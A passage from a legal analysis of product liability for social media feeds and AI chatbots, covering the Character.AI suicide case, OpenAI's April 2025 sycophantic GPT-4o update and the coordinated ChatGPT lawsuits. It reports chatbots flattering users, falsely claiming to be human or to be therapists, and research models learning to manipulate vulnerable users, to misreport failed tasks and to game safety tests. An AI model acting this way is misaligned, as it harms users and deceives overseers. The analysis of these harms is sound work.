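Meta asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused in June 2026. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She reached a similar conclusion about YouTube. Godoy reported for Reuters that Kuhl also relied on the repeated instructions to the jury not to consider content.

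Both companies said they would appeal. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, a critical commentary, argues that the theory behind the verdict matters even if the companies win on appeal, because it may give later plaintiffs a way around the usual legal barriers. That seems right, but much of the verdict depends on where the line between design and content falls, and an appeal court could draw it differently.

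In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided that it could not yet hear Meta's pretrial appeal over Section 230 in the federal cases. The court found that the statute offers a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Companies may therefore have to go through a trial before an appeal court decides whether training a recommender for engagement counts as design.

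The second Los Angeles test case also left the question unanswered because Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection in November 2026, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

That month a California appeal court also limited who can rely on negligence. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. School districts had sued mainly over the counselling and other resources that they said social media addiction had cost them, Goldman explains in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*. Kuhl had emphasised in 2023 that the companies' conduct affected young users directly, and the effect on a school's budget is less direct. Strict liability would probably not have helped the districts, because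 it generally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and the districts' losses were financial.

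## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a chatbot's design before a federal court

Judges can try to separate the design of a social media feed from its contents, because other people post most of what children see there. That is harder with a chatbot, because the company's own model writes the replies. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, had to decide whether product liability law could apply to a chatbot app that a mother blamed for the death of her 14-year-old son. Conway let most of the case go ahead, but the parties settled before trial.

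### The death and the complaint

Character.AI is an app for talking to "Characters", which are chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities, teachers or therapists. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021, just after leaving Google, which had cited its safety policies in refusing to release their earlier chatbot model to the public. In its 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gives the facts as the mother, Megan Garcia, alleged them, because a judge must assume at this stage that a plaintiff's allegations are true.

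Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023. He talked mainly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he became withdrawn, and he later did worse at school. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the app and suspected social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the Characters.

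Some of the features Garcia attacked were ordinary parts of an app. Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and displayed moving dots as if a Character were typing. Other features were patterns in the language model's output. Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", many insisted that they were real people, and some claimed to be mental health professionals. Garcia also objected to particular things the Characters said to Sewell about sex and suicide.

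### Whether the app was a product

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Florida's supreme court has adopted an older Restatement that gives examples of products but no definition, so Conway looked at how other judges had treated software and media. Courts generally do not count ideas, words or pictures as products. They had rejected product claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the literature for *Dungeons & Dragons*. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver and did not object to any idea in it.

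Conway found that Garcia's complaints concerned both the app's content and its design. The content complaints were about the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. The design complaints were about the missing age checks and reporting tools, the lack of a way to exclude indecent material, and the Characters' human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated Character.AI as a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

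Lawyers differ over how much weight to give that condition. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) quote it but say the court determined that Character.AI was a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* treats it as a limit, so the app is a product only if the defect arises from its design. A commentary reposted as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* goes further and limits the product claim to age checks and content controls, leaving out the conversations.

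Winston & Strawn's reading fits Conway's words best, because she made the app's status as a product depend on the kind of claim Garcia was making. The narrowest reading overlooks the human mannerisms, which she listed in the same sentence as the age checks. Conway assumed that the alleged defects existed and applied neither the consumer-expectations test nor the risk-utility test, so she did not find that the app was defective. Her order is also a trial judge's view of Florida law, which other courts are free to reject.

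### The free-speech defence

The defendants' other main argument, based on the First Amendment, would have ended the whole case. The amendment stops the government from restricting speech, and it can also limit private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to penalise it. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive the Characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could argue on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller defend the rights of young male customers.

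Conway did not accept that the chatbot's words were speech. The company had compared its Characters to video game characters and to people on social media, and the Supreme Court has protected both video games and the way platforms select posts. Conway thought the company had never explained how its Characters were similar, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owner writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the owner's expressive choice. But if the owner tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and leaves the judgement to the model, perhaps no human has made that choice. Conway found Character.AI's output closer to the second situation. She was "not prepared" to hold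 that the output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the argument again.

The best argument for the defence is based on the listener's interests. Someone who asks a chatbot about religion or politics may learn from the answer whether or not anybody meant to express it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the company quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the amendment refers to "speech", not speakers. If juries can award damages for harmful answers, a cautious company may block whole subjects, which would also prevent adults from discussing grief or despair with its chatbot. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, supported the company's request for an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) treats both civil liability and government regulation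 as threats to speech.

Barrett's distinction is also less damaging to developers than Conway's order suggests. A company that writes behaviour rules and trains a model to follow them has made choices about what the model should express, even if it did not choose each sentence. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's order with a Georgia state ruling that was more sympathetic to this kind of argument and suggested that chatbot output could be expressive.

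A chatbot's maker can be liable for some of its output even if that output is speech. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed. But defamation is a long-established exception to free speech, and romantic role-play with a teenager is not defamation. If Conway had called the output speech, Garcia would have had a much harder case over what the Characters told her son.

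Garcia answered that the company wanted to extend the protection for human expression to an "unpredictable" system whose workings people cannot fully examine, let alone control. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that she compared the chatbot to a parrot. Her argument is hard to reconcile with her design claim, because she had to separate the words from any human choice to defeat the free-speech defence, but trace the harm to the company's choices to prove a design defect. The company had the opposite problem, since the more firmly it claimed the words as expression, the harder it would be to disown them.

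Garcia could use Hilbert's comparison of a language model to a die to argue that, even if nobody was speaking in any one sentence, the company still influenced how likely the chatbot was to produce it.

### Design and expression in a trained model

Conway's distinction between design and expression worked well for Lyft's app, which could distract a driver whatever it displayed. In a chatbot, the same training produces both the manner of a reply and its message, so a court cannot examine the design apart from the message the way it could examine the paper apart from the poems in Kuhl's comparison with Shakespeare's sonnets.

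Conway's own examples show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's design from what it says. She counted human mannerisms such as "Uhm" as design and described the Characters as "programmed" to use them. But "Uhm" is part of the model's output, probably learned from human conversation and perhaps encouraged by a prompt. When she upheld Garcia's consumer-protection claim, she attributed the Characters' insistence that they were real people to "anthropomorphic design decisions", although "I am a real person" is also a statement with a plain meaning. When she ruled that Google might be liable as a component maker, the alleged defect was the human-like nature of the model itself. Her order therefore already allows a claimant to challenge some of what a model has learned to say.

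The Libertarian Guide commentary also points out that Conway could not avoid calling the chatbot's output expression in her opinion. Treating the output as expression brings back the free-speech defence, but otherwise her exception for "ideas or expressions within the app" has little left to cover. She could leave this unresolved on a motion to dismiss, but at trial a judge would have to tell the jurors which parts of the conversations they could hold against the company.

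That judge could rule that only the app surrounding the model counted as design. Jurors would find this rule easy to follow, but it might exclude most of what mattered. For example, the app lacked an age check, but it was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and Sewell was 14. Confirming his age would have helped only if the company had also raised the limit or given teenagers a more restricted version. A filter for indecent content is more closely connected to the harm, but it would have to work by examining what the model wrote.

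It would make more sense to distinguish a model's tendencies from its individual replies. Suppose a model often stays in a romantic role when a user who appears to be a child mentions suicide. Training produces that tendency, and testers can measure it across thousands of simulated conversations. The company can reduce it by changing the reward signal or by adding a filter that interrupts the role-play and directs the user to help. The last reply Sewell received would have been unremarkable in a romantic story. The danger came from continuing the story with that user at that moment. A court could therefore find the design defective without deciding that nobody should ever read such a reply.

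The company would answer that testers can detect the tendency only by reading the model's output, so damages would still penalise content. This serious objection would probably defeat a claim that a model was too likely to defend some political opinion. It has less force here because a rule about when to break off a role-play with a child does not favour any idea over another, and adults could still read the same fiction.

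If a court accepted a chatbot's tendency as part of its design, it could apply both of Florida's tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, Garcia could have relied on the age rating, because a parent would hardly expect an app rated for 12-year-olds to engage a 14-year-old in sexual role-play. She could also have relied on the company's slogan, "AI that feels alive", which the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* quotes. Pariente's reasoning in *Aubin*, that makers should answer for expectations they create, would support the argument from the slogan, although the company could reply that lifelike Characters were what it had promised.

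Under the risk-utility test, interrupting role-play only for minors would sacrifice little value, U in the formula. The number of injuries this would prevent would be much harder to estimate. Users create many of the Characters by writing a name, a description and a definition. Garcia alleged that these Characters still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data, but she would have needed experiments to prove it, such as running the same description on a differently trained model.

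### The settlement and later cases

Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google in January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reports. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court ruled on whether the design was defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had warned that early wins like Conway's order might give plaintiffs "false hope" about such lawsuits.

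Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone with a new claim against the company may have to compete with its other creditors, and could then find Conway's ruling on Google more useful than her ruling on the app. She held that Google might be liable because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology and supplied computing power tailored to Character.AI's needs.

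Other developers are still contesting both halves of her order. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a federal case in California, a father blames Google's Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). This argument resembles Kuhl's view that a product must be static, and it has the same weakness. The plaintiffs replied that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes suits over a 2025 university shooting in which OpenAI has also told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product.

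Courts had still given no definitive guidance on free speech by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). A month later, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on children's social media feeds. The judge told the companies that algorithms which predict what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech, a position close to Barrett's distinction. That ruling may help claimants like Garcia, but it concerned software that selects posts, and a chatbot's written reply looks much more like speech.

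## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a harmful trait that training produced

Garcia's case settled before anyone had to prove that a particular training decision had changed what a chatbot wrote. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for flattery, and the company's behaviour rules discouraged it, but OpenAI itself traced the flattery to changes in training. The episode is therefore a good test of what a court could treat as the design of a trained system.

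### How OpenAI chose the update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

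HH combined changes to the use of feedback and memory with fresher training data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

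The tests before release did not measure sycophancy. HH did well in the A/B tests and on offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model mainly endangers its own user. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from people who had talked to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The discrepancy would matter in a negligence case because a company can more reasonably overrule vague unease than a warning about a specific danger.

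OpenAI released the update, called HH, on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd praise; the model had praised one user's idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" as having potential. The company later acknowledged more serious effects, such as validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that this earlier version, called GG and dating from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

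### Why approval produced flattery

People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed people's preferences between chatbot answers in a dataset from Anthropic, a rival AI company. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 per cent. A model trained on the data also favoured truthful answers.

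Training can turn a modest preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what reinforcement learning does to a model's answers:

**new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", e is about 2.718, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user. Agreement then rises to 40 per cent if β is 2 and to 65 per cent if β is 4. These numbers are illustrative, but Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards commonly favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

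OpenAI could have foreseen the problem. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described a small model trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations, and to pretend that a failed booking had succeeded. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no substantial change after the training.

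OpenAI could reply that these users were simulated and that their ratings were the only reward, whereas ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among many. That is a fair reason not to have expected such extreme manipulation, but it hardly excuses overlooking flattery. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had already told its staff and the public, in the Model Spec, that ChatGPT should avoid it.

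Later evidence from real users supports the same explanation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

### What a reasonable alternative would have been

HH violated the Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy, but its training followed the recipe, so a design-defect claim fits better than a manufacturing-defect claim. The reasonable alternative design would then be a different recipe or a change to the software around the model.

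The easiest alternative design to prove would be a version OpenAI had already built. GG was running in ChatGPT the day before the release, and the other finalists had passed the same intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI could not plausibly call these versions infeasible, and their scores would show what users would have lost without HH. However, GG also flattered users, and an expert would have to test the other finalists to find out whether they did so less.

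Changing the reward signal would address the cause more directly. OpenAI could have given the thumbs data less weight or penalised agreement with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreeing would keep agreement at 20 per cent. To apply such a penalty, the training system would need to recognise false beliefs reliably, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a user's account of a quarrel with a relative.

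According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI later used a reward of this kind, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores in training. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent lower for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these results show that a less flattering model was possible, but not how much the reward contributed.

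OpenAI could also have changed the training data, such as by adding examples of polite disagreement or discarding ratings that seemed to reward flattery. To get rid of the goblins, it removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the data. Flattery is harder to filter because it can't be identified by particular words.

New behaviour rules alone would have achieved little, since the existing ones already discouraged sycophancy. Changes outside the model can take effect quickly. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt in an evening, though it considers prompts less effective than training. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and would add parental controls. ChatGPT also reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, which can reduce their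 exposure without changing the answers.

In 2026 OpenAI also described safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that builds up over time. OpenAI reported that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. This would help a claimant because it suggests that ordinary users give up very little for the protection.

The lack of a sycophancy test, like the decision to overrule the expert testers, is better evidence of negligence than of a design defect. A test is not an alternative design, because running it would not have changed HH unless OpenAI had acted on the result.

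### Comparing two versions

The table applies the risk-utility test to two versions of a chatbot. Version A flatters users, and version B is the same model trained with a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented figures per million conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of injuries, averaging $20,000 each | $100,000 | $40,000 |
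| Needless refusals | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of needless refusals, at $5 each | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Extra training and testing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $105,000 | $66,000 |

Version B prevents $60,000 of injuries for an extra $21,000, so version A looks defective. That conclusion would change if a needless refusal cost users more than $14.75 on average, or if version B still caused four injuries per million conversations and so prevented only $20,000 of injuries.

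Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. Most of those conversations presumably injure nobody, so the injury rate must be far lower, but no figures exist for it.

The harm from a needless refusal is just as uncertain. It is negligible for someone who wanted a joke but could be serious for someone who needed medical information. A less flattering model may also be less pleasant to use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Jurors should probably give some weight to users' enjoyment, as they would to the Pinto's styling. They have less reason to count the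 visits OpenAI loses, since a user who spends less time with a flattering chatbot may be better off.

### Evidence that developers can reduce the harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an October update to GPT-5, which more than 170 clinicians helped to develop or assess. The update covered conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that responses that fell short of its standards were 65 to 80 per cent less common than with the August version.

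Clinicians reviewing difficult conversations found that the updated model gave 39 per cent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the updated model scored 92 per cent for compliance with OpenAI's standards, compared with 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5.

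These figures use different baselines and different conversations, so they do not contradict one another, but each side in a trial could cite the one that helped its case. The clinicians also agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a response was desirable. More importantly, OpenAI counted bad responses, not injuries, so a court would still have to estimate how many people the better responses would have protected.

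In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could develop safer training methods. They chose ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, and small open models that showed them. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time and studied one another's results.

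The researchers scored each method by how far it moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on just one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held back another benchmark to check whether the improvements were general.

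The best method for each failure beat the original model on that held-back benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed methods. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. In an early trial on a commercial model, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

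This research could make it much cheaper for claimants to develop an alternative design. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of computers for training. That partly answers the Kansas court's worry that developing an alternative would make small cases uneconomic. A claimant would still need a copy of the developer's model, and the fact that agents found a method in 2026 does not prove that OpenAI could have used it in April 2025.

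The agents' methods also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers' check for lost abilities could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so a developer could argue that these safer models were noticeably less useful. The approach also works only for failures that somebody already knows how to measure, as was the case for sycophancy well before HH.

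### Effects that developers may not foresee

Some effects of training are much more surprising than flattery. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a model that had been through safety training and trained it further on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Other researchers produced similar behaviour by training models on risky financial advice.

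Zhang and colleagues found the effect even in models trained on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, although training on the most downvoted answers did more damage. They also tried different learning schedules on the financial advice, hoping the models would learn the narrow lesson without the broad misbehaviour, but found no meaningful improvement.

Before Betley's result, a developer could hardly have predicted that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile in ordinary conversation. Developers now know that narrow training can have broad effects, even if they cannot say which ones. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require the maker to have predicted exactly how it would happen. Surprise will therefore become a weaker excuse, especially for a developer that releases a retrained model without testing it broadly.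 It may be little excuse under *Barker*, where jurors judge the product with hindsight.

The alternative a claimant proposes can also have unforeseen effects. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent manipulation by having AI judges remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. A court should therefore be wary of an alternative that looks safer on one benchmark.

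### Chance and hindsight

Chance also complicates the comparison. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how much the wording varies. Depending on the model, the decision about whether to comply changed between combinations for 18 to 28 per cent of the prompts. A claimant's transcript therefore proves what the chatbot wrote that day but is weak evidence of how often the design produces such replies.

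Training results also vary at random. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models repeatedly on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. An expert who retrained GPT-4o once with the thumbs signal and once without it might therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the signal. Training each version several times would give more convincing evidence, but would be much more expensive.

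The problem is worse when injuries are rare. Suppose a developer could test versions A and B from the table on a million conversations each. We would expect five injuries from A and two from B, but by chance B would cause at least as many as A in about one test out of six. In practice, developers measure bad responses, which are more common, and leave others to infer the effect on injuries.

Even accurate injury rates may not prove what caused one person's injury. If version A causes five injuries per million conversations and version B causes two, version B would have prevented 60 per cent of version A's injuries. A claimant with no other evidence could then show that the defect was more likely than not the cause. If version B caused three, the figure would be 40 per cent and the same claimant would lose, although version A had injured many people unnecessarily. A transcript would help,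 because an expert could replay the conversation hundreds of times on both versions and compare the replies at the critical moment.

Jurors would judge OpenAI's decision with hindsight. They would know that the testers had been right, and they would probably not hear about similar warnings that came to nothing. Before the release, OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease. But the research on sycophancy, Anthropic's test and the testers' objections all came before the release, so the decision was a mistake even allowing for hindsight. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

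HH, the April 2025 update, was in use for about five days, whereas GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and remained the default until August 2025. Anyone suing over GPT-4o must therefore establish which version they used. The reward signal that OpenAI added in April cannot have caused flattery in earlier versions.

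## The ChatGPT cases in California

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update. His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They cannot blame the reward signal that OpenAI added in that update, so they challenge the design of GPT-4o more broadly. Their case is now part of a large group of cases in which a California judge will probably have to decide whether product liability law covers ChatGPT.

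### One judge for the whole group

The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on 3 February, coordinated twelve cases from four counties as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts one judge in charge of the exchange of evidence and pretrial motions, which avoids conflicting rulings on the same legal question. The cases remain separate lawsuits and can have separate trials. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing just eight of them would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

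OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing by a ChatGPT user. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases, including any demurrers, until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines probably objected partly because of this delay, since their case was the oldest.

The lawyers' memorandum describes the eight cases in the original request. Five concern suicides, two of them by teenagers under 18. The other three were brought by people who survived what they describe as delusions brought on by ChatGPT. In all eight, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for harm in or after April 2025. They bring claims in strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn.

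Four of the bereaved families also rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate is difficult for them to meet, because a company can train a model that encourages suicide without anyone there intending it. The design claims do not require such intent.

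By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No ruling on a demurrer or trial date was known by then. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from the same day, the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Their claims about ChatGPT's design therefore remain allegations.

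### How the families use the two tests

The Raines rely on both tests from *Barker* in their complaint. Under the consumer-expectations test, they say nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then give him encouragement and practical information about suicide during a crisis. Under the risk-benefit test, they say the dangers of this design outweighed its benefits and safer designs were available. They also ask the court to order alternatives that would require OpenAI to check users' ages, give parents controls and alerts, refuse requests about methods of self-harm in a way that users cannot get round, and end such conversations automatically.

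The Raines say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. If so, these changes seem feasible, because OpenAI could detect the danger and knew how to make its model refuse firmly. It would only have had to make the flags trigger refusals, so C, the cost of the alternative, looks small.

The value that users would lose, U, is harder to dismiss. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Ending all those conversations might leave some people worse off, since a few may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. Users would lose much less if the model refused to discuss methods but kept talking and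 kept directing them to other people. The Raines' case is stronger if they argue for that version.

In one of the newer cases, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon, sued in October 2026 over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, that April. He alleges that ChatGPT adopted the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted to keep the boy engaged. He also alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The San Francisco Focal quotes Habib as saying, "We felt that our son is totally safe." Many parents would probably have felt the same, since Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork.

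The alternatives in Habib's case are the two things ChatGPT allegedly failed to do. Alerting emergency services is the harder one, because OpenAI would need to know where a user was and whom to call in every country. GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default model eight months before Mathias died, so the case probably concerns a later model. If so, OpenAI can point to the safer responses it announced in October 2025, and Habib may need to show that the company could have done even better.

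The lawyers who asked for coordination listed five features that they say made users psychologically dependent. The table pairs each with an obvious alternative.

| Alleged feature | Possible alternative | Where OpenAI would make the change | What users might lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that stores intimate details | No stored memory of such details, at least for minors | App | Help suited to their circumstances |
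| Human-like mannerisms and empathy | A plainer style | Training and system prompt | Warmth |
| Sycophancy | A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Training | Some enjoyment, and some answers refused needlessly |
| Pressure to continue the conversation | Fewer follow-up questions | Training and system prompt | Very little |
| Availability at all hours | Limits on long sessions | App | Help at night |

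Constant availability is the weakest item on the list, since a library that never closed would share it. It might be dangerous in combination with the others, because a chatbot, unlike a friend, can flatter someone at any hour. The pressure to continue the conversation is a better target, because users would hardly miss it if it were removed.

Some lawyers doubt that alternative designs make sense for language models. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that they may not fit the usual analysis because no specific piece of programming produces a given output. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody can explain in any detail why such a system picks one word over another. This would be a serious problem if a family had to find the cause of one sentence, but they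 can test whether a filter or a different training reward makes dangerous replies rarer without explaining any single reply.

This opacity also hurts OpenAI because of California's burden of proof. Once a family has proved that the design caused the death, OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and it loses if nobody can tell whether they do. The risk-benefit test is therefore more attractive to plaintiffs in San Francisco than it would be in a state that follows the newer Restatement.

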